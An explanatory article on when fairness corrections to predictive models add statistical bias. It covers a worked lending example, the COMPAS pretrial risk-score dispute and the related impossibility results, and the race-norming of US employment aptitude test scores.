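# When making a model fairer means making it statistically biased, and how often that happens

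## What statistical bias is, and when a fairness correction adds it

Banks, courts, hospitals, insurers and employers use predictive models to help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial and who receives extra care. A model takes what the organisation knows about a person and returns a score, usually an estimate of the chance of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying or a patient falling ill. The organisation then turns the score into a decision, most often by acting if the score is above a threshold. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how these scores and decisions affect different groups, such as races, sexes or age bands, and what to change when the result looks unjust.

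A model can produce unequal results for two groups because its predictions are wrong for one of them, and fixing those errors makes it more accurate. But accurate predictions can also produce unequal results when the outcome is more common in one group. Making the results equal then requires moving the scores or decisions away from the best available prediction. People arguing publicly about "debiasing" often confuse these two situations, partly because they use "bias" for both the fault and the remedy.

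### Bias as a number

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and the same model can meet one while deviating from another. In their example, an algorithm helps allocate health care, and its decisions will shape the future population. Its designers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they want instead of the one they have, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a monograph on search and recommendation, makes a similar distinction, using "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for a judgement about it. According to the monograph, designers sometimes add a bias on purpose, often to offset another.

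Only the statistical sense reduces to arithmetic. Write S for the score, Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and G for the group. The statistical bias of a model for group g is the average score in the group minus the average outcome in it:

bias(g) = E(S | G = g) − E(Y | G = g)

A positive number means that the model overstates the group's chances, and a negative one means that it understates them. The gap has to be systematic to count as statistical bias. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) contrast systematic error with random error, which can make a single result wrong but cancels out over many. They rightly add that the statistical sense does not cover every risk people mean when they complain of bias, which is a good reason to keep a separate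 word for unfairness.

The same check goes by other names. Medical statisticians call the comparison of average predicted risk with the overall event rate "calibration-in-the-large" (*Calibration*, an article on clinical risk models). In computer science, *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) uses "accuracy in expectation" for a predictor whose average prediction equals the average outcome. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) applies the check to each group, but it takes the absolute value of the average error and does not divide by the group's share of the population. On that measure, a group that makes up a tenth of the population and has scores 10 percentage points too high has an error of 0.01, so comparing figures from different papers takes some care.

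### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 people have an 80% chance of repaying and 40 have a 40% chance. In group B, 30 people have an 80% chance and 70 have a 40% chance. The lender's score equals each person's true chance of repaying.

The remaining terms are easiest to learn on these people. Let D be the decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

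- The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, P(Y = 1 | G = g). It is 64% in A and 52% in B.
- A score is calibrated by group if, among people given the same score, the outcome occurs at the rate the score states in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. The lender's score passes by construction.
- Selection rates are equal if the lender approves the same share of each group: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). Papers also call this demographic or statistical parity.
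- The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g).
- The false positive rate is the share approved among people who would not repay, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g).

Calibration is a stricter test than zero bias because it applies at every score, not just on average. It still describes groups of people, and *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, warns against reading a calibrated score as the probability for any one individual. The chapter also says that ordinary training often produces approximate calibration by group without being designed to, provided the model can infer group membership from the data. A standard model fitted to US census records to predict income was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

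The lender now needs a cutoff for approving loans. Suppose it earns 2 units on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when scores are calibrated by group, the cutoff with the lowest expected loss is the same for every group and depends only on the costs of the two mistakes. It equals the cost of a wrong approval divided by the combined cost of a wrong approval and a wrong refusal. For this lender, that is 3/(3 + 2), or a 60% chance of repayment.

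At a 60% cutoff, the lender approves 60 people from A and 30 from B, for selection rates of 60% and 30%. On average, 72 of the 90 repay. Among people who would repay, 75% in A get a loan, compared with only 46% in B. The false positive rates are 33% in A and 13% in B. Yet the bias is zero in both groups. When base rates differ, a calibrated but imperfect score cannot in general also equalise both error rates.

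Not every gap in error rates between groups is a defect that needs correcting. Bharti and colleagues give breast cancer screening as an example, where older women are generally at higher risk. Forcing equal false positive rates across age groups might mean missing more cancers among the older women.

### Equal approvals by two routes

Suppose the lender still makes 90 loans but, by choice or because a regulator insists, gives 45 to each group. Fifteen people in A with an 80% chance of repaying lose their loans, and 15 people in B with a 40% chance get loans instead. Expected repayments fall by 15 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 6, from 72 to 66.

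The lender can equalise selection rates without changing the scores by using a separate threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that this is the best rule with equal selection rates, and that the best rule with no fairness constraint is a single threshold on the true probabilities. The lender's cutoffs are 80% in A and 40% in B. Because many applicants share a score, it also has to choose by lot among those at the cutoff, selecting 45 of 60 in A and 15 of 70 in B. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, show that the optimal rule includes such randomising when scores can tie at the cutoff.

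The two cutoffs are the same distance from 60%, 20 points, because the groups are the same size. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the cutoffs when both kinds of mistake count equally as 1/2 plus t/(2p) for one group and 1/2 minus t/(2p) for the other, where p is each group's share of the population and t sets how strong the correction is. The smaller group's cutoff moves further, four times as far if that group is a fifth of the population.

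The other way is to keep a single cutoff of 60% and change the scores. Fifteen people in B must have their scores raised from 40% to at least 60%, which raises B's average by at least 15 × 0.20/100 = 0.03. Fifteen people in A must have theirs lowered from 80% to just under 60%, which lowers A's average by slightly more than 0.03. If no other scores change, B's average is at least 0.55, compared with a true value of 0.52, and A's is a little under 0.61, compared with a true value of 0.64.

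Whether the lender uses two thresholds or alters the scores, the same people get loans and the same 66 repay. But only altering the scores adds statistical bias to them.

A designer could hide the bias by raising those 15 people in B to 60% and cutting the other 55 lower-rated people in B from 40% to about 34.5%, which returns the group's average to exactly 0.52. The group average would then pass the check, but calibration would fail at both altered values, so a careful auditor checks calibration as well as the average.

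Methods that reshape the whole set of scores tend to add more bias than this minimum. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe one that replaces each person's score with a percentile within their own group, so that one cutoff selects an equal share of each group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also uses ranks. It orders each group by score and, at every rank, moves the two groups' scores towards a weighted average, leaving whatever fraction of the original difference the designer chooses. With weights of one half and no difference left, the top 30 in each group keep 80%, the next 30 get 60%, and the last 40 keep 40%. Both groups now average 0.58, which is 0.06 too low for A and 0.06 too high for B. If the designer leaves half the difference, the middle 30 get 70% in A and 50% in B. The bias is then 0.03 in each direction, and a cutoff of 60% gives the same decisions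 as it did with the original scores.

If the list of approved applicants comes out the same, it makes no difference to those applying that day whether the adjustment is made to the scores or to the decision rule, but it matters to anyone who uses the scores afterwards. A lender that uses the altered scores to set aside reserves against defaults, or to price its loans, will expect at least 60% of those 15 borrowers in B to repay when 40% will. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues for keeping the prediction separate from the decision rule. It points out that a decision-maker who wants to apply a fairness constraint needs scores calibrated within each group, or a way to convert the scores, before they can work out the trade-off.

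Using different cutoffs for different groups does not always depart from the best prediction. Suppose the lender's original score wrongly gave 50% to people in B who in fact repay 60% of the time. A cutoff of 50% for B and 60% for A would then hold both groups to the same actual chance of repayment. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) treats such group-specific thresholds as equivalent to calibrating the model and applying one threshold to everybody. It is therefore hard to tell whether two cutoffs depart from the best prediction without checking the calibration of the scores.

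### A correction that adds information

So far the lender could distinguish only two kinds of applicant. Suppose it obtains a new variable, such as a record of rent payments, and finds that 15 of the 70 lower-rated people in B have an 80% chance of repaying. The old score of 40% was right on average for the 70, so the other 55 must have about a 29% chance. With the same 60% cutoff for everyone, B's approvals rise from 30 to 45, while A's stay at 60. Of the 105 borrowers, 84 repay, the same 80% as before.

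| | One cutoff, original scores | 45 approvals from each group | One cutoff, new variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, A and B | 60 and 30 | 45 and 45 | 60 and 45 |
| Repaid | 72 of 90 | 66 of 90 | 84 of 105 |
| Repayment rate | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 75% and 46% | 56% and 58% | 75% and 69% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 33% and 13% | 25% and 31% | 33% and 19% |
| Lender's gain, in units | 90 | 60 | 105 |

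The bias remains zero. The original score was correct on average for group B, but it did not separate good risks from bad ones within a large block of people. The selection rates still differ, at 60% and 45%. But a lender with money for only 90 loans could now equalize them without reducing repayments. It could give 45 loans to each group, all to people with an 80% chance of repaying, and 72 would still be repaid.

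A new variable will not necessarily favour the group that is behind. If the rent records had picked out 15 good risks among A's lower-rated people instead, the gap would have widened. In lending, though, there is some reason to expect new data to help the group that is behind. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. A noisier signal leaves more room for extra data to improve predictions. Their paper studies the "frontier", the set of models that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. A fairness-accuracy trade-off exists only relative to the available models, and the rent records added a better one.

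### Where a correction can act

Designers can intervene at six places between the raw records and the person who gets the loan:

- the target, meaning the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict;
- the data, by adding people or variables, or by reweighting what is there;
- the choice of model, by picking from several that predict about equally well the one with the smaller gap between groups;
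- the score, by adding points or converting it to a rank within the group;
- the threshold;
- the final list, by reserving places or changing the order.

Better data and a better target can remove error, and choosing among equally good models need not add any. Changing a calibrated score directly adds bias almost by definition, while changing the threshold or the final list changes the decisions but not the score. Reweighting removes error if it makes the sample more like the real population, but it adds bias if it makes the groups look more alike than they are, because the model then fits a population that does not exist.

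You cannot tell from the decisions alone whether the designers made the correction before, during or after training. Zeng and colleagues build one procedure that resamples the training data, one that weights mistakes differently by group during training, and one that sets a threshold for each group afterwards. All three aim for the same classifier, the most accurate one possible within a given limit on the gap between groups.

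Three questions therefore apply to any real case: what did the designers change, did any group's average error grow, and what did the change make worse, by which measure?

How much a fairness correction loses depends on the measure. In the lending example, approving 45 applicants from each group reduces repayments by 8% but the lender's gain by a third, from 90 units to 60. The lender could also have equalised by approving 30 from each group. That would have kept the repayment rate at 80%, but 30 good borrowers in A would have gone without loans and the gain would still have fallen to 60. Approving 30 from each group gives a higher repayment rate than approving 45 (80% against 73%) but fewer repaid loans (48 against 66). Each swap loses the same amount here because there are only two kinds of applicant, but Zeng and colleagues prove that in general the loss curve is convex, meaning that each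 further step towards equality loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Closing the last part of a gap therefore tends to lose the most accuracy.

Real credit data show the same ordering of costs. *Classification* examines US Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on about 174,000 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. In the original analysis of those data, a single threshold earned more than a rule with equal true and false positive rates, which in turn earned more than a rule with equal selection rates. Equal selection rates also left Black applicants with a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants. This harms the favoured group as well as the lender, because the group's approved members default more often, which worsens the group's record.

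### Accuracy against which record?

These calculations all assume that Y correctly measures the outcome of interest. In the Federal Reserve data, Y was whether a person fell 90 days late on any account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account, within a set period. This is related to, but not the same as, repaying a particular loan. Records can also be wrong more often for one group than another, which researchers call label bias.

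If the lender's office logged one in three repaid loans as a default among the lower-rated people in B, the records would show a 40% repayment rate for these people when the true rate was 60%. The original scores would be unbiased relative to the records but would understate group B's true repayment rate by 0.14, because that rate would be 66%, slightly above A's. Approving 45 people from each group would then reduce the number of repayments by three rather than six. The altered scores, which seemed to overstate B's rate by 0.03, would actually reduce the 0.14 error by 0.03.

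*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds the same effect in a formal model. When the training data are biased, a firm that adopts a fairness constraint can sometimes do better than one that maximises measured accuracy. But the paper also finds that applying a constraint naively to biased data can make the unfairness worse.

The problem is harder when the recorded outcome is itself someone's past decision. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) separates the decision on record from the decision the person deserved, and shows that a single rule generally cannot predict both well. A rule that departs from the record may therefore be less accurate or more accurate. Determining which requires an assumption about what people deserved, and the data cannot test that assumption directly because nobody observes what people deserved. *Classification* argues that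 if people cannot agree on an adequate target in such cases, it may be right to stop using the model.

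## Pretrial risk scores: equal false positive rates against calibrated scores

Many US courts give judges a risk score to help them decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The best-known tool is Northpointe's COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software returns several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new offence. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A high score can keep someone in jail, so being flagged is a burden, unlike being approved in the lending example. A false positive is a person flagged as a risk who would not have reoffended.

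### Two sets of figures from one county

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested these scores and concluded that they were biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial ones, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and as flagged if their score was medium or high.

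| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe responded with the figures in the last row. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard predictive parity, which requires that a flag carry the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Other critics of the investigation checked calibration, and COMPAS also roughly met that standard for race, but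 not for sex. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

ProPublica also ran a regression and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same criminal record and the same later offending. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so this gap does not prove that race itself raised the scores. The comparison holds later offending fixed, as a false positive rate does, so a calibrated score can produce the same gap if the questionnaire picks up differences in risk that the regression's few variables miss.

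The data also had a flaw. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the two-year dataset left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the share of flagged people who reoffend but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that started the argument remains after the correction.

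### The arithmetic that links them

Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right because their figures are tied together. Take N defendants with a base rate of p, so that pN of them reoffend. The court flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of these, which makes TPR × pN correct flags. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

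FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those flagged as high risk reoffend (PPV), and 60% of those who reoffend are flagged (TPR). If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the score correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. If 40 people in the second group reoffend, the score correctly flags 24 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the 60 who don't, a rate of 27%. The first group's rate is higher because it has more reoffenders, so more people are flagged, including more by mistake, and there are fewer non-reoffenders. The court could raise the second group's rate to 40% by flagging eight more people who will not reoffend, but then only half of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first.

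By the same formula, most of the Broward gap comes from the difference in base rates of recorded reoffending. If Black defendants had the white base rate but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%, which accounts for 17 of the 21 points between the races. Giving white defendants the Black base rate instead, with their own PPV and TPR unchanged, accounts for 15 points. The rest of the gap arises because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, an effect partly offset by the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants.

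Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff score for flagging a defendant too low. Chouldechova found that the error rates were unequal at cutoffs across the range, including the higher one these critics preferred.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this result for the scores themselves, with no cutoff involved. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. No scoring procedure, human or machine, can meet all three unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

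Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of py + (1 − p)x. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so p = x/(1 − y + x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0).

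This argument uses calibration only to set each group's average score equal to its base rate, which is what it means for a score to have no statistical bias. So when base rates differ, an imperfect score must be statistically biased for at least one group if it gives reoffenders the same average score across groups and does the same for non-reoffenders.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that, under the exception for equal base rates, the conditions can be met by giving everybody the same score, but this would not help a judge.

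### Ways out, and which of them bias the score

A court that wants equal false positive rates across races must accept a tradeoff. The simplest method is to use a separate cutoff for each race, which adds no statistical bias to the scores but holds people of different races to different standards of risk.

Setting a separate cutoff for each group can equalise one error rate, but usually not both. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equality of both the true and the false positive rate "equalized odds". Moving the cutoff traces a curve of true positive rates against false positive rates for each group. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may not cross anywhere useful. The court can solve this by using two cutoffs within a group. It flags everyone above the upper cutoff, nobody below the lower one,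 and a random selection of the people in between. This lets the court move the group to a point below its own curve that matches the other group's rates.

Decisions about the group that is easier to predict therefore become as poor as decisions about the other group. Hardt and colleagues count this as a merit, because weak predictions then hurt the institution, which can improve them by collecting better data. They also show that a court that only wants equal true positive rates doesn't need a lottery.

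The lottery also leaves the original scores unbiased, but its output no longer works as an estimate of risk. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of adjustment to COMPAS scores and tried imposing equal error rates while training a new model. Both approaches matched the error rates but lost calibration.

They then looked for a method that keeps calibration and equalises just one kind of error between groups. They proved that the best possible method is to withhold information. For a random share of people in the better-predicted group, the court replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. This makes the scores less informative, but they stay calibrated and the group average doesn't change, so there is no statistical bias.

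Suppose that two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.40, and that their non-reoffenders have average scores of 0.34 and 0.25. To close the gap between those averages, the court must replace the individual scores of 60% of the second group with that group's base rate ((0.34 − 0.25)/(0.40 − 0.25) = 0.60). The average score of the second group's reoffenders then falls from 0.63 to 0.49, while the first group's stays at 0.66. Closing the gap between non-reoffenders therefore widens the gap between reoffenders from 0.03 to 0.17, and Pleiss and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable.

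The method did not work for COMPAS. Black defendants who did not reoffend had such high average scores that matching them would have required making the predictions for white defendants worse than assigning them all the white base rate. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most useful change would be better data or better variables for predicting Black defendants' outcomes.

A fairness method that ignores information the court has is troubling, because the same technique can be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. One in five people of each race reoffends, and the official detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. Black defendants get individual scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, while every white defendant gets 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet no white defendant is detained,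 so calibration is weak evidence that a score is fair. Banks similarly ignored individual information when they judged minority applicants by neighbourhood alone, a practice known as redlining.

### What equal error rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which detention rule is best once a court has chosen its fairness criterion. They scored a rule by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount c for each person detained, where c is the harm of detention measured in crimes. Detaining someone with risk r gains r − c on average, so without a fairness criterion the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c.

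As in the lending example, the best rule with equal detention rates uses a separate cutoff for each group. So does the best rule with equal false positive rates, though its cutoffs are different. A third criterion requires equal detention rates only among people who are alike on factors the court considers legitimate, such as prior convictions. The best cutoff then depends on both race and those factors.

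The proof for equal false positive rates works by swapping people within the same group. Any rule that does not use a cutoff within each group must detain some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. If the court releases some of those lower-risk people, it jails fewer people who would not have offended. It can then detain higher-risk people until the number of mistaken detentions returns to its original level. Detaining a higher-risk person is less likely to be a mistake, so the court can detain more people in total with no more mistakes, and so prevents more crime.

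To estimate the size of the tradeoff, they took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and predicted who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Their own model, trained without race, ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They required every rule to detain 30% of defendants, about the share with medium or high COMPAS scores. They set the cutoffs on one part of the data, measured the outcome on the other, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

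With a single cutoff, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. Each fairness criterion removes one of these gaps, or a version of it, at a price:

| Criterion | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
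| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the person would have gone free under the single cutoff, and the rise in crime is also measured relative to that rule. Under both rules, 300 of 1,000 defendants go to jail, but equalizing false positive rates would jail 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 riskier ones.

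The 7% rise is from a fairly small number. About 16% of defendants in ProPublica's violent-crime sample had a violent arrest within two years. Together with the detention figures, this suggests that under the single cutoff, roughly 60 of every 1,000 defendants would be released and then arrested for a violent crime. By this rough calculation, for every 1,000 defendants, closing the 18-point gap in false positive rates would lead to about four more violent arrests (a 7% rise) and put 42 people in jail who would otherwise be at home.

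The estimate also treats all violent crimes as equally serious and all detentions as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects. Arrests are an imperfect record of offending, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the problem is smaller for violent crime than for minor offences.

### Do unequal error rates show that something is wrong?

Equal base rates would not have ended the dispute. Suppose everyone in one group of 100 people has a 30% risk of reoffending. In a second group of 100, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the base rate is also 30%. A court that detains everyone above 40% will detain nobody from the first group and 50 people from the second, 25 of whom would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is zero in the first group and 36% in the second, even though the scores are accurate and the cutoff is the same.

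Economists call this infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the court treats that group. A double standard would show up at the margin, among people the court only just detains or only just releases.

A common test for discrimination compares how often decisions succeed in each group, such as how often approved borrowers repay. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) built an alternative that estimates the decision cutoffs and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the common test can give misleading results there.

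Northpointe's defence has the same weakness, because the share of flagged people who reoffend is also an average over everyone above the cutoff. In the example above, moving some of the second group from 50% to 90% risk would raise that share without changing how the court treats anyone. Calibration is a better check because it compares people with the same score, but a score can be calibrated even if someone has discarded useful information.

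In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude that courts and lenders should usually estimate risk as accurately as they can and then apply one cutoff to everyone. They argue that forcing error rates to match often means flagging some low-risk people in one group and clearing some high-risk people in the other, which can harm both groups. They allow exceptions, such as a lender that uses different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

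Even with this explanation, the gap harms people when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova shows that the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, then at the Broward rates, Black non-reoffenders would spend about six more days in jail on average than white non-reoffenders, a difference that their later conduct does not justify.

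Data on scores, outcomes and group membership also cannot show whether a score uses race improperly. Hardt and colleagues construct two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score relies on race or a stand-in for it. In the other, it relies on wealth, which directly determines whether people repay their loans and also differs by race. The data follow exactly the same pattern in both cases, so no test that uses only these data can tell the cases apart. Unequal false positive rates are poor evidence that a score is inaccurate, but they do show which group's members are more often labelled high risk among people who do not reoffend.

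### Nearly equal error rates

The impossibility results are about exact equality, and a county might well accept approximate equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates. This leaves open how far the data can be from both conditions when the permitted gap is, say, five points.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that allowing small differences between groups often leaves many ways to satisfy several fairness measures at once. If false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy may each differ by up to γ between groups whose base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of five points and the 12-point gap in Broward, that share is 97%. They found no such formula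 when they replaced accuracy with positive predictive value (PPV), so they counted the possible combinations on a grid, across all pairs of base rates. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

Suppose the county removed the flag from a random 35% of the flagged Black defendants. By ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for all Black defendants would fall to 29%, against 23% for white defendants. Their true positive rate would be 47%, against 52%, and their PPV would stay at 63%, against 59%. All three gaps would be below six points, but about 480 Black reoffenders would lose their flags, on top of the 532 whom COMPAS already missed. A higher cutoff for Black defendants would miss fewer reoffenders than random removal, but it would also raise their PPV and widen the PPV gap.

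Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, covering school exams, student grades, loans, diabetes and US census records, for sets of people a model could select while keeping all three measures nearly equal, and often found them. In the census data on travel time, where base rates differed by as much as 21 points between races, such sets existed at sizes from 5% to 55% of the population. In the data on a Ukrainian language exam, a difference in base rates of only six points between the sexes was enough to rule them out, probably because the outcome was rare.

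The search used the true outcomes, so these results prove only that a suitable list exists. A court has to choose defendants before it knows who will reoffend, and a model trained on the available variables may never find that list. None of the five datasets comes from criminal justice.

### Public opinion and the courts

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States which compromises they would accept in automated decisions. Each participant considered one of four scenarios, one of which involved a system that predicts reoffending to help set prison sentences. Participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker in three of the four scenarios. Their choices between fairness, accuracy, privacy and security depended heavily on the setting, and they tended to see an unfair result as an inaccurate one.

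That last finding suggests that many people do not recognise the conflict in Broward County. But the survey did not include a direct question about it. For simplicity, its example of bias was favouring brunettes, and people do not expect brunettes to have a different base rate. Participants might answer differently if the less biased system had to depart from accurate predictions.

US law is a serious obstacle to race-specific cutoffs. With such cutoffs, a judge could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant who poses the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect this would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard US courts apply to government decisions. Like Pleiss and colleagues, they tested their corrections on past records, not in a working court. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, but Corbett-Davies and Goel describe these as a way to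 remove an error from women's scores, not add one.

A county can also reduce the harm without treating the races differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data to make the predictions more accurate, or raising the cutoff for everybody so that fewer people of any race are jailed by mistake. The county could also respond to a high score with something milder than jail, such as supervision in the community, so that a false positive would restrict someone's freedom but not put them in a cell for weeks.

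## Hiring tests: scores adjusted by group, and the law that banned it

Researchers tested race-specific cutoffs for pretrial detention only on past records, but public employment offices in the US adjusted job applicants' test scores by race for about ten years. In 1981 the US Employment Service, a branch of the Labor Department that supports state employment agencies, began encouraging them to convert each applicant's aptitude test result into a rank within the applicant's own racial group. The agencies could then refer applicants from each group to employers at about the same rate. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

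### Percentiles within each group

The test was the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which measures cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. State agencies had long used it sparingly, mostly to screen out people below a low minimum score. By 1980 the Employment Service had concluded from a large body of research that the test could predict performance in nearly any job, and that agencies should refer applicants from the top score down. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. (A standard deviation measures spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

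A gap that large put employers at legal risk. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act also forbids disparate impact, which means using a neutral test that screens out one race more often, unless the employer can show that the test relates to the job. According to *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), a critical history by the psychologist Gottfredson, Employment Service officials feared that employers would avoid a test with so large an impact. They accepted that adjusting the scores would lose some productivity, but thought the country would lose more if employers balanced their workforces by cruder methods.

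To convert the results, an agency first combined each person's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score to a percentile using one of three tables, for Black, Hispanic and all other applicants. The tables came from samples of workers who had taken the test in earlier studies. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. The agency merged everyone into one list and referred people in order of percentile. Employers saw the percentile but not the size of the adjustment, and agencies did not tell applicants that the groups had separate tables.

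Many states adopted the practice, but their use of it was limited. *The VG-GATB Program*, a chapter of a National Academy of Sciences panel's 1989 review of the test, reported that 40 states had introduced the system in at least one local office. A Labor Department notice of December 1991, reprinted in the department's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), put the number at about 30. Some of those states used it in only one office, and no office used it for most of its referrals. Also in December 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* that state agencies were giving the test to about 600,000 applicants a year.

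### What the adjustment did to the predictions

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants have scores with the same spread but averages one standard deviation apart. An employer that accepts everyone above the higher group's average takes 50 people from that group and 16 from the other. Ranking people within their own group has the same effect as adding one standard deviation to every score in the lower-scoring group, so an employer filling the same 66 jobs would take 33 from each.

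The better the test predicts job performance, the more this adjustment distorts the predictions. The panel estimated that GATB scores had an average correlation of 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With that correlation, a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the test will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations better at work. So if the test predicts equally well in both groups, adding one standard deviation to the lower group's scores overstates that group's performance by 0.3 standard deviations, a statistical bias that the Employment Service introduced deliberately.

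Adjusting the scores lowers the performance of the people hired much less than one would expect from the score gap. With a single cutoff, the 66 people hired perform 0.37 standard deviations better on average than people picked at random from the 200. With adjusted scores, that advantage is 0.33 standard deviations, about 11% smaller.

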